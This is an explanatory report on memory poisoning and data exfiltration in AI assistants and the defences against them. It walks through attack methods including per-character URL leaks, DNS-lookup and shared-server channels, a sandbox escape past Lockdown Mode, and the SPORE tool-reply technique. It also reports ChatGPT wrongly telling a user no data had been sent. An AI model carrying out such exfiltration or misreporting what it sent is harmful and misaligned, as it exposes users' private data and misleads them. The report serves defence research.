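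Ouyang and Hou first ran scripted tests of three kinds of memory poisoning. All three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests used no live model and always produced the same result, so they confirm that the mechanism works as intended but don't measure how often it would stop a real attack. In a live trial with GPT-5.3-Codex, a poisoned summary triggered the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

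MemLineage also checks where individual arguments came from, so it can allow some actions that broader labels block. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that marked the whole context as untrusted allowed none of the actions the user wanted. MemLineage recovered nine, in some cases by replacing an attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill. It let through none of the attacker's values.

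The weights are the weak point of this method. The simplest setting gives every earlier entry in the context a weight of 1, which is safe but marks many entries as untrusted. A second language model can judge influence more finely, but its scores may decline with each summary. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the software ignores that link and, finding no other ancestor, labels the entry trusted. An attacker can get the same result by making the second model score a link too low, or by getting text into memory through a write that records no link.

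A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded ancestor. This closes the last of these gaps, but it also stops the assistant from acting on a reminder the user saved directly, such as one to send a monthly report.

### Lowest trust and revocation

ClawMMU gives a derived memory entry the lowest authority among its inputs, without estimating how much each input influenced it. The model always counts as an input of the lowest authority, because hidden instructions may have steered what it wrote. Everything the model saves is therefore treated as evidence, which it may read but cannot use to justify an action. Only the user can raise an entry's authority, by approving it directly or in advance.

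When the model calls a tool, the software traces each important argument to its origin. In Hu and colleagues' example, a forged invoice leads the assistant to save an account number, and weeks later the assistant tries to send money to that account. The number came from the invoice, so the software refuses the payment unless the user approves. It also refuses an account number the model invented, because it can't trace that number to any source.

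ClawMMU also lets the user withdraw trust from a source after the assistant has derived entries from it. Every source has a counter, and each derived entry stores the counter's value at the time of writing. If the user reports the invoice as forged, the invoice's counter goes from 0 to 1. The next time the assistant retrieves a summary of the invoice, the software finds the old value 0 and no longer trusts the label stored with the summary. Ruth could invalidate the bookkeeper note and everything the assistant had derived from it by reporting the client's file, without having to find the note first.

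The counters are stored outside checkpoints, the saved copies of an agent's state that developers restore after a crash or a mistake. Otherwise, restoring a copy from before Ruth's report would make the note valid again. According to a comparison by Hu and colleagues, MemLineage carries labels through memory but cannot revoke what the assistant derived from a bad source.

ClawMMU does not control which tool the model calls, so a poisoned memory could still prompt a harmful action that uses only approved values. ClawMMU also doesn't guarantee that private data stays private. Someone has to review every tool and mark which arguments need checking, and Hu and colleagues identify wrong markings as the main remaining risk. They have no test results yet, but plan to measure how often the user would have to approve an action. Because the model wrote almost everything in an assistant's memory, whether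 people tolerate the design will probably depend on how often they have to give approval.

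## Restricting what leaves the assistant

Trust labels depend on software that records where each stored entry came from, and OpenAI's help pages do not establish whether ChatGPT keeps such records. A developer without these records can still limit where the assistant may send data or what a request may contain. Blocking sinks by label turns them off only in some chats, but these limits apply to every chat, so they still work when a poisoned entry looks trustworthy to the software.

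OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. An attacker can keep rewording a note until it gets into memory, but the stolen data still has to leave through software that the developer built or installed. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will deceive the worker, so a separate system caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes. OpenAI says most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and most fail because the trained model refuses. Limits on sending data are meant for the cases where the model doesn't refuse.

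### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's best-documented limits concern web addresses. Sites commonly log the full address of every request, so an attacker who gets the model to add private data to a link can read the data in the log. The assistant may make the request in the background, while loading an image or previewing a link, so the user may never see it.

After the ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. The ZombieAgent attack got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in email unless they met conditions such as appearing in a well-known public index, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026). This fix would have stopped the attack Radware demonstrated even if ChatGPT still blocked combining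 memory and connectors in only one order.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a broader version of the rule. OpenAI has a crawler that records public web addresses, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT loads the page. If it hasn't, the software either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. An address that was public independently of the chat is much less likely to contain private information from it.

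OpenAI considered a simpler rule that would allow only well-known sites and found two problems. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on the attacker's. A short list of permitted sites would also produce frequent warnings, and users who see too many learn to click through them.

Anthropic tightened a similar rule for Claude. Willison (2026) describes an attack in July that extracted a user's name, home city and employer, the sort of details assistants keep in memory. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could supply the next addresses to open. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

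### What the choice of address can reveal

Even if ChatGPT opens only public addresses, its choice among them can leak information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker with a large enough blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. Hidden instructions can tell the model which character each page stands for. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this method. The check confirms that an address is public, but the attacker may still own the site and read its logs.

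The amount of data that leaks per visit depends on how many pages the attacker can use. Opening one of *n* pages reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each visit reveals at most about 5 bits with 36 pages and 12 bits with 4,096. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so leaking it takes at least seven visits with 36 pages and three with 4,096. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could teach the model a vocabulary of thousands of addresses.

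Rehberger proposes that ChatGPT either refuse to load the same full address twice in one session or reuse a stored copy. An attacker with 36 pages who sees the visits in order could then learn at most about 140 bits per chat, or 27 letters and digits. If the requests arrive out of order, which Rehberger says can happen, the limit is 36 bits, or about seven characters, which is enough for a short password but not a tax return. An attacker could get more by using more pages, or by leaving a note in persistent memory so that the message continues in the next chat, where the count starts again. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already limits repeat visits.

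He also understands that ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat. This is sensible when the user types a link and wants the page opened. But unless the software makes an exception for pasted text, it would also allow a link in a client's message that Ruth pastes into the chat.

Rehberger considers the public index a significant improvement but warns that OpenAI's developers must remember to apply it to every new feature. His earlier attack on the macOS app succeeded because OpenAI had protected the web version before the app. The check does not block hostile text on pages that ChatGPT is allowed to open, which could still plant an entry in memory.

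### Safe Url

In March 2026 OpenAI described Safe Url, a safeguard designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to find another way to do the task. OpenAI refers readers to its January post for the technical details, so the detection seems to rely on the public index. The software apparently treats any address that nobody has published before as one that might contain secrets, without searching the address for them.

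An index check suits an assistant with persistent memory because it needs no list of secrets. It treats a new address as suspicious wherever its contents came from. A filter that looks for details from the current chat could miss a bank's name that the user mentioned a month ago and the software has just loaded from memory.

Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, and pages and bookmarks that the model opens in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The interactive parts of apps and the programs that ChatGPT builds in its Canvas editing workspace run in an isolated sandbox that can detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent. But when an email connector sends a message, it passes a recipient and text to the mail service without using an unfamiliar web address, so checking an index of public pages doesn't show whether the message should be sent.

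### Fixed limits on recipients and other fields

For connectors, OpenAI offers Parameter Constraints, a setting for Enterprise administrators described in its whitepaper. A parameter is a field in the request that the model writes, such as the recipient of an email. The administrator sets a rule for the field, and the software rejects any request that breaks it. OpenAI gives these examples:

- an email tool may send only to addresses in approved domains;
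- an email search may return only messages from approved senders;
- a file may be shared only with people in the company's domain;
- a GitHub tool may fetch issues only from the company's own repositories.

ChatGPT also gives the model the rules in advance, so the model can explain a limit to the user and suggest an allowed request. The software still enforces the rules if a planted note leads the model to try to break them. If Ruth worked for a company that allowed email only to its own staff and a list of clients, the planted instruction to copy in her supposed bookkeeper would fail.

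The second and fourth examples restrict what comes in. A limit on senders would have stopped ZombieAgent when the stored entry told ChatGPT to fetch the attacker's email, provided the attacker was not an approved sender. Administrators can therefore use the same feature to restrict both sources and sinks.

Parameter Constraints depend on how well the administrator writes them. If a rule accepts any address containing the company's name, an attacker can register a domain that includes it. If a rule approves a public email service's domain, anyone can open an account there. Besides the main recipient field, the rules need to cover copied recipients, forwarding and any mailing list that outsiders can join. The GitHub example has another gap, because outsiders can usually write issues in a company's public repositories.

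A rule that restricts recipients doesn't check content, so an assistant could follow it and still send an employee's medical details to a colleague at an approved address. OpenAI offers a domain restriction that limits external calls to approved domains for supported apps, including Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, but it also checks only the destination.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode combines many limits on sending data out. It restricts browsing to stored pages, disables Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving Canvas code network access. OpenAI first offered the mode to companies and schools and opened it to all accounts, including free ones, in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. OpenAI warns that hostile instructions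 can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or the ability to share a conversation, and it does not limit network access in Codex. Ruth's assistant could therefore still save the fraudster's note on Monday and load it on Friday in Lockdown Mode. Whether it could then send the email depends on her account.

On personal accounts and self-managed small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks only the app actions that conflict with its protections. OpenAI's page lists a few unavailable features, such as Finances in ChatGPT, but has no full list of blocked actions. Ruth would have to send a harmless test email to find out whether sending still works.

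In managed workspaces, an administrator creates a role for Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. If another role allows something that the Lockdown role restricts, the restriction takes priority. To help administrators decide which app actions to leave on, OpenAI provides this ranking of exfiltration risk:

| OpenAI's rating | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | The app's operator receives the request |
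| High | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | An attacker could read whatever the assistant writes |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | It changes something outside the chat, so it is riskier than reading |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | It changes nothing, but it can supply private data to steal |
| Medium | Searching an index managed by administrators | It can reduce outgoing requests, but it can still expose private data |

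OpenAI recommends against giving Lockdown users any high-risk app actions and advises caution with medium-risk ones. It rates no app action as low risk.

The second row can be hard to apply because visibility depends on where the assistant writes. Commenting on a file is safe if only Ruth's colleagues can open it, but if the file is shared with a client, the client can read the comment too. An administrator who can't tell which files outsiders can see should leave the action off, as OpenAI also advises.

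The ranking also covers only how data leaves the assistant. Reading a trusted Gmail account has a medium rating because doing so sends little to an attacker. But ZombieAgent got its full instructions by having ChatGPT read a trusted Gmail account, so administrators need a control on incoming text too, such as the limit on email senders.

### Three routes that OpenAI had missed

A limit on sending data covers only the routes the developer knows about. In 2026 Check Point Research, a security company's research team, published three routes in ChatGPT that such limits did not cover. OpenAI has closed all three.

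Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) examines the isolated container in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked the container from connecting to the internet but not from looking up domain names, which it treated as part of the container's normal operation. A lookup turns a site's name into a numeric address by passing the name through a chain of servers to one that the domain's owner can run, so the name itself can carry data to that owner.

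The model treated the container as sealed, so it did not classify the lookups as a data transfer and neither refused nor asked the user for approval. Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. A user who suspects a leak therefore can't rely on the assistant's account of what it sent.

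The demonstration also shows that even a channel carrying only a few characters at a time could leak sensitive data, because the model can reduce a document to a name and a diagnosis. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* on 8 September. Code in a container sometimes needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let every container fetch them from one internal server. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach that server. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the login details for fetching packages also let a container change certain notes attached to the packages. Containers from other accounts could read those notes, so an attacker's chat could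 leave a task there and collect the answer.

The victim's chat first needed an instruction to check the notes, which could come from a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a custom GPT. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that in Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email through the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session within a single turn. A planted memory entry might also have worked as the instruction, though the published accounts do not describe that version.

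The victim's data never went to an outside website, so a check on web addresses could not have caught the leak. A small "Talked to Gmail" label appeared in the chat, but according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the user to intervene. OpenAI retired the server. Developers of similar products should check whether any internal service that isolated code can reach lets one user's code write data that another user's code can read.

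The remaining finding was a way to bypass Lockdown Mode itself. When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a preview inside the chat. OpenAI put the preview in a sandbox and intercepted its attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, which were free of its restrictions. A second frame inside the previewed page had its own way of opening windows, which OpenAI had not intercepted. The Hacker News reports that the attacker's content could then run outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode no longer limited it.

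A user could trigger the attack by chatting with a malicious custom GPT. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app, the window opened without a click and sent the user's messages to the attacker's server. According to Clubic, OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked.

The company Parameter Labs had disclosed another flaw in the same preview feature a week earlier. An attacker could share a ChatGPT conversation containing a web page, and if the recipient clicked the preview once, the page's code ran with the recipient's logged-in account. Lockdown Mode doesn't change conversation sharing, and neither preview flaw was in the model. Developers testing a limit on what the assistant can send therefore have to examine the whole application, including display features that seem unrelated to sending.

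### When the connector belongs to the attacker

The limits described so far try to keep data from reaching an outsider, but the operator of a connector receives data whenever the assistant uses it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, studied an operator who exploits this. Their attack, called SPORE, collects a user's stored memories through ordinary tool requests. (They are a different team from the one that built MemPoison.)

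Many products give each user a separate memory store, so one user's questions can't retrieve another's records. SPORE leaks data without breaking that separation, because the victim's own assistant retrieves the victim's records and puts them in a request to the attacker's tool.

The attack targets assistants that search memory automatically at every step. The software searches for records that resemble the user's message, then searches again using each tool's reply. A malicious tool can therefore influence which memories the assistant retrieves.

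An attacker could put an instruction to send back the records and a topic to search for in the same reply. Gao and colleagues found that this works badly because the software searches with the whole reply. The instruction is the same each time, so searches for unrelated topics, such as health and finance, return many of the same records. SPORE separates the two:

1. The tool's first reply contains only an instruction to keep calling the tool and pass along what memory returns. The instruction stays in the session's context.
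2. Each later reply contains only a topic. The software retrieves matching records, and the model includes them in its next request to the tool.
3. Before the assistant reaches its limit on tool calls, often 5 to 20 per user message, the tool leaves an instruction that restarts the process later. It can stay in the current session or go into persistent memory.

The attacker tries to get as many different records as possible from few calls. Because the attacker sees every record that arrives, the tool can choose each new topic based on the records it already has. It alternates between topics close to those records and topics far from all of them, switching when it stops finding anything new.

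Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on an assistant whose memory held 200 records from medical conversations. They then used their own test accounts and data to try it on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. The table gives the percentage of records that reached the attacker.

| How the user used the malicious tool | Test assistant with GPT-5-mini | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|
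| Frequently | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
| Occasionally, then asked other questions in the same chat | 47.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 |
| Once, then asked everyday questions in new chats | 76.5 | 34.0 | 29.5 |

In the first row, the test used the tool 200 times, and the best of three older methods extracted 30.0%. The 47.0% in the second row came from 20 uses of the tool, compared with 14.0% after one use.

The third row shows what persistent memory adds. One use of the tool planted an instruction in memory, and later questions retrieved it and restarted the theft. After 200 further questions on the topic the instruction was written to match, the attacker had 153 of the 200 records. When the questions had little to do with that topic, the attacker still got 42.0% of the records.

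Users would sometimes notice a problem, because with GPT-5-mini the assistant answered their question properly in 61.5% of cases under frequent use and 67.5% after a single use. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did so in 98.0% of single-use cases, so users would be much less likely to notice.

The attacker may also learn whose records these are. If the malicious tool requires users to sign in, the access token that the assistant presents can contain the user's identity. Companies use these logins to attribute actions to the right person, but the same information lets the tool sort stolen records by name.

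Gao and colleagues did not test ChatGPT. ChatGPT apps cannot browse the memory store, but SPORE doesn't need that access because it works entirely through the requests that the model writes. ChatGPT's design may still slow the attack if it searches memory less often than the test assistant did. But if an assistant loaded a complete list of memories into every chat, the attacker would not need to choose topics.

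Reviewing a connector before installing it doesn't prevent this attack, because the operator can later change the tool's replies without changing anything on the assistant's side. An administrator who inspects every new action would also miss the change, since no action is added. This supports OpenAI's decision to rate even the read actions of untrusted apps as high-risk.

### Limiting what a connector can learn from memory

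Gao and colleagues tested two defences that use language models to stop SPORE. Adding a rule to the system prompt against sending private data reduced the share of stolen records from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having a second model remove suspicious instructions from tool replies reduced it only to 54.0%. SPORE automatically rewrites its instructions over many rounds to find wording that works, so a determined attacker can adapt to both defences.

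One proposal is to separate memory by tool as well as by user. The platform would classify records by sensitivity, and ordinary software would restrict each tool to the records it is allowed to receive. A weather tool, for example, might get only the user's home city. Its proposers have not built or tested this system. The hardest part is that one model usually reads all the retrieved records and writes all the requests. Software that compares a finished request with the forbidden records may miss a paraphrase.

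Restricting the fields in a request avoids the need to recognise a paraphrase. If a weather tool accepts any text as its query, the model can put an entire medical record in one request. If the tool instead accepts only one of 1,000 cities and one of seven days, there are 7,000 possible requests, and each reveals at most about 13 bits. A record of 300 letters, at just under five bits a letter, would take about 110 requests to send. At 5 to 20 calls per message, the attacker would need 6 to 22 user messages to get one record, and the log would contain an unusual number of weather requests.

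The developer could also allow only the user's messages, not tool replies, to trigger memory searches. The tool could then no longer control which records the assistant retrieves, though it could still request any retrieved for the user's own question. The assistant would also miss some useful memories. For example, if a calendar tool returned an appointment in Lisbon, the assistant would not recall that the user has a sister there unless the user mentioned the city.

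Neither measure fully solves the problem for tools that need free text, such as a web search or a design service. The developer could have a separate model write each request to these tools using only the user's message and the records that the tool is allowed to receive. The Canva flyer for the dog-walking business would still mention the business, but the model writing the request would have no access to memories about the owner's health. However, a person or program must first sort the memories, and many entries don't fit one category. For example, a note that the owner can't walk dogs on Thursdays because of dialysis contains both opening hours for the flyer and health information.

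## Asking for approval when a rule would block useful work

Suppose an honest client emails Ruth to ask when she can finish a translation, and she tells the assistant to reply using what it knows about her week. The assistant has to read an outsider's email, draw on memory and send a message. Same-session exclusion, a send block and taint labels would each block this request. Products usually let a person approve an exception in such cases, so the protection then depends on whether that person notices when something is wrong.

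### ChatGPT's permission levels

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings that control when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected app. The table applies them to two steps from the attacks described earlier.

| Setting | Fetching an attacker's email from Gmail | Emailing Ruth's tax figures |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks |
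| Allow low-risk actions | Probably goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

OpenAI treats an action as riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The standard account-wide setting doesn't include "Allow all actions", but a user may be able to choose that option for a single app.

These levels depend on the type of action, not on what led the model to request it. If reads are allowed, ZombieAgent's stored pointer could make the assistant fetch the attacker's email without an approval prompt. A malicious app that offered only searches could also collect memories the way SPORE does.

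A single approval can also turn off later approval prompts. Besides "Allow once", the approval card may offer an option to allow future low-risk actions or, on some personal accounts, "Always allow". "Always allow" isn't available to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. If a task triggered by an incoming email needs approval, it pauses, so the user may have to judge a request they didn't make.

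### What a prompt has to show

On the Friday of the attack, an approval card that mentioned only a Gmail message to Ruth's bookkeeper would look normal. To catch the leak, Ruth would need to see the exact address and the full text of the message. The card should also show her request, which was only a question about expenses, and that the address came from a file a new client shared on Monday.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows the problem.

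They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
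| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helped, because the estimated effect ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fullest prompts.

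Ruth's case is a chain of this kind that spans two sessions. The approval prompt can show her that the address came from Monday's file only if the system keeps the same records of origin that trust labels require.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the site Hyrax, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

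The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They may just want a different plan, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

People outside the software industry did better in an experiment, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or deny every action allowed 40.3% of these. The experiment involved no attacker, and some of the extra actions may have seemed helpful, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed.

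Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and getting fewer prompts did not make them more careful.

Uninformative prompts make the problem worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions, the connections built into custom GPTs, among products that ask for permission without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents handling files. In 80 of them, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear.

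A product shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. In an OpenAI forum post, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user who approves the same Notion updates every time asks for a way to make that approval permanent. Such a setting would save clicks, but it would also let through an update influenced by a planted memory without asking the user.

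### How PerMIT works

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from AWS AI Labs and Stony Brook University, is designed to reduce the whole problem to approvals of exact pieces of text. Like CaMeL, it splits the work between two models. The protected model talks to the user, plans and calls tools, while the reader, which has no tools, searches and summarises untrusted text. Ordinary software controls what passes between them.

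Suppose Ruth's assistant used PerMIT and her new client's file contained a real deadline as well as the planted note:

1. The assistant opens the file. The software stores the text as untrusted and gives the protected model only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.
2. The reader summarises the file. The software stores the summary as untrusted too and returns another handle. It can display the summary to Ruth without letting the protected model read it.
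3. In a later chat, Ruth asks the assistant to email the deadline to her proofreader, whose address she types. The reader searches untrusted memory for the deadline, and the protected model gets a handle. It would get the same handle if the search had found nothing.
4. The protected model calls the email tool with the address and the handle. The address passes because Ruth typed it, but the handle triggers a confirmation gate.
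5. The gate shows Ruth the exact text behind the handle, its source and her original request. If she accepts, the software sends that text and keeps an approved copy for use with the email tool. If she refuses, the software sends nothing.

The planted note can't prompt the protected model to send Ruth's tax figures, because the model never reads it. Unlike sink blocking, PerMIT still lets the assistant email a detail from an outsider's file. If the model needs to read a stored text to plan, the user can approve the text for reasoning, but this approval doesn't authorise the model to pass it to a sensitive tool such as email.

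PerMIT also treats pasted text as untrusted, so a client's message would not gain Ruth's authority if she pasted it into the chat. This works only if the software can tell typed text from pasted text.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design:

- **Action Integrity:** every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
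- **Reasoning Integrity:** hidden text cannot change what the protected model does unless it also changes what the gate displays or what the user decides there.

The second theorem compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices by the model, but different untrusted text. If the full record of displays and decisions is the same in both runs, the model's actions and replies are too. An attacker can therefore influence them only through something the software has shown and logged.

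Both theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays text faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that the user intends every approval. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the theorems for a single user and conversations of any length. The check applies to a formal model of the memory interface, so a product's implementation could still have bugs. The model also leaves out timing, which an outsider might observe.

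### The result on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, Das and colleagues' benchmark of attacks like the one on Ruth, by placing the hostile text directly in untrusted memory. They ran both the assistant and a script that tried to pass the retrieved text to the email tool.

No attack succeeded against any of the seven assistant models when a language model made the decision at the gate, whether that was the assistant's own model or one of two small Qwen models. Jiang and colleagues report twenty cases per configuration for the benchmark's existing defences, and PerMIT's percentages are consistent with twenty as well. With so few cases, the true attack success rate could still be about 16%, as in MemLineage's trial of the same size.

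The result is also weak evidence of how well the approvers judge. Even when the gate accepted every request, the attack succeeded in 10% of cases on two models and in none on two others, so most attacks failed for other reasons and few tested the approver's judgment. The attacker also did not rewrite the text to fool a particular approver, which Jiang and colleagues leave as an open question.

### What an approval authorises

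PerMIT ties an approval to an exact value and a named tool, but not to a purpose, a date, a position in the request or the other values sent with it. The assistant can reuse that value with that tool without asking again for as long as the software keeps the approved copy.

Ruth could therefore expose private information through approvals that each seemed reasonable. Suppose she approves the new client's address so that the assistant can email a quote. Later she approves a summary of the client's file for reasoning and misses a line saying that the client also handles her bookkeeping. When she next types a message containing her income, the protected model could send it to that address word for word without another approval, because she typed the message and has already approved the address for email.

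Every step satisfies Action Integrity. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a careless approval can mislead the model and that approved values can combine harmfully. They suggest reviewing related memories together, but have not tested this. A stricter gate could require approval of the whole message each time, including recipient, text and purpose. This would stop the harmful combination if Ruth read the prompt, but she would have to approve messages far more often.

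"Trusted" in PerMIT means that the user authorised a value, not that it is true. If Ruth approves a false tax deadline, the assistant can repeat it indefinitely. PerMIT also has no tested equivalent of ClawMMU's counters for withdrawing trust from a source.

The design can divide reviewing among many people by sharing entries once enough of them have approved. In the main setting, an entry needs ten approvals for a tool, of which an attacker may control two. If each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry 60% of the time, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. A separate route through a dispute panel raises the limit on a poisoned entry's chance of getting through to 0.9% per attempt.

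The limit depends on the reviewers. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test, the chance that eight reviewers all miss the problem is 0.864⁸, or 31%, and the panel would almost always clear the entry. That test measured how well reviewers spot dangerous commands, which is a different task, but the low rate is a reason for a deployment to measure its own reviewers first. Sharing also can't help with memories that nobody else should see.

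### Who should approve

In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. However, Anthropic sells the product that uses the classifier, and the commands came from coding, not email. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that tracks where data came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions cut one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%.

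Models also block legitimate work. In PerMIT's harmless tests, the assistant's own model refused 3% to 14% of requests at the gate, depending on the model, and the small Qwen models refused 5% to 34%. An approving model also has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to persuade it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is unclear or it lacks context. A model can't tell whether an address belongs to Ruth's bookkeeper unless a source it trusts contains the answer.

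Ruth does know, so using both a model and her judgment seems sensible, but how they are combined matters. Yan had a model screen actions and send doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people could overrule every warning and approved those actions 46.1% of the time.

Letting either the model or the person refuse a request would be safer. If their mistakes were independent, a model that misses 11% of attacks and a person who misses 86.4% would together miss 9.5%. At that level of attention, the person adds little protection, and the assistant would block more legitimate requests. People help most when they see few prompts and the questions depend on things only they know. For Ruth, the software could let through values she typed for that request, a model could refuse requests that conflict with what she asked for, and a prompt could appear only when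 a stored address is about to receive something for the first time. The prompt would show the address, the message and the file the address came from, so she could confirm that the address is her bookkeeper's.

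## Testing the separation and counting its cost

Labels, write rules, send limits and approval prompts can all fail, and each also blocks some things the user wants the assistant to do. A developer choosing among them needs to know how often attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the assistant can still do. Trojan Hippo, the benchmark by Das and colleagues, measures both on the same assistant.

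### How Trojan Hippo works

The assistant in the benchmark can read, search, send, answer and forward email in a simulated inbox. Its memory is an explicit list, Mem0, a search over old transcripts, or a sliding window, which keeps the whole conversation history in the context until space runs out, then drops the oldest text.

Das and colleagues assume that the attacker can only send email, knows the system prompt, the type of memory and the tools, and learns that an attack has worked only when stolen data arrives. They deliberately assume a well-informed attacker because a defence that holds against one should also hold against an attacker who knows less.

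Each test has three stages:

1. The attacker's email arrives, and the user asks the assistant to read the inbox.
2. The user holds up to 100 harmless sessions with the assistant.
3. In a new session, the user asks for help with finance, health, a legal matter, tax or identity documents, and types in private details.

The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails those details to the attacker.

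Software writes the attack email by trial and error. One model proposes versions, the software runs the assistant against each in a fresh environment, and a second model scores the result from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. The search keeps a varied pool of candidates so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It starts again for every combination of topic, memory type and defence, so the search against the length cap, for example, could favour short emails. Das and colleagues then tested the best email from each search on four cases whose names and wording did not appear in that search. Across the five topics, this gives 20 cases for each combination of memory type and defence.

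To test whether a planted entry loses its effect over time, the 20 cases were run three times each, for a total of 60 runs at each number of later harmless sessions. With no defence, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked often immediately after planting and about as often 100 sessions later.

### Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini

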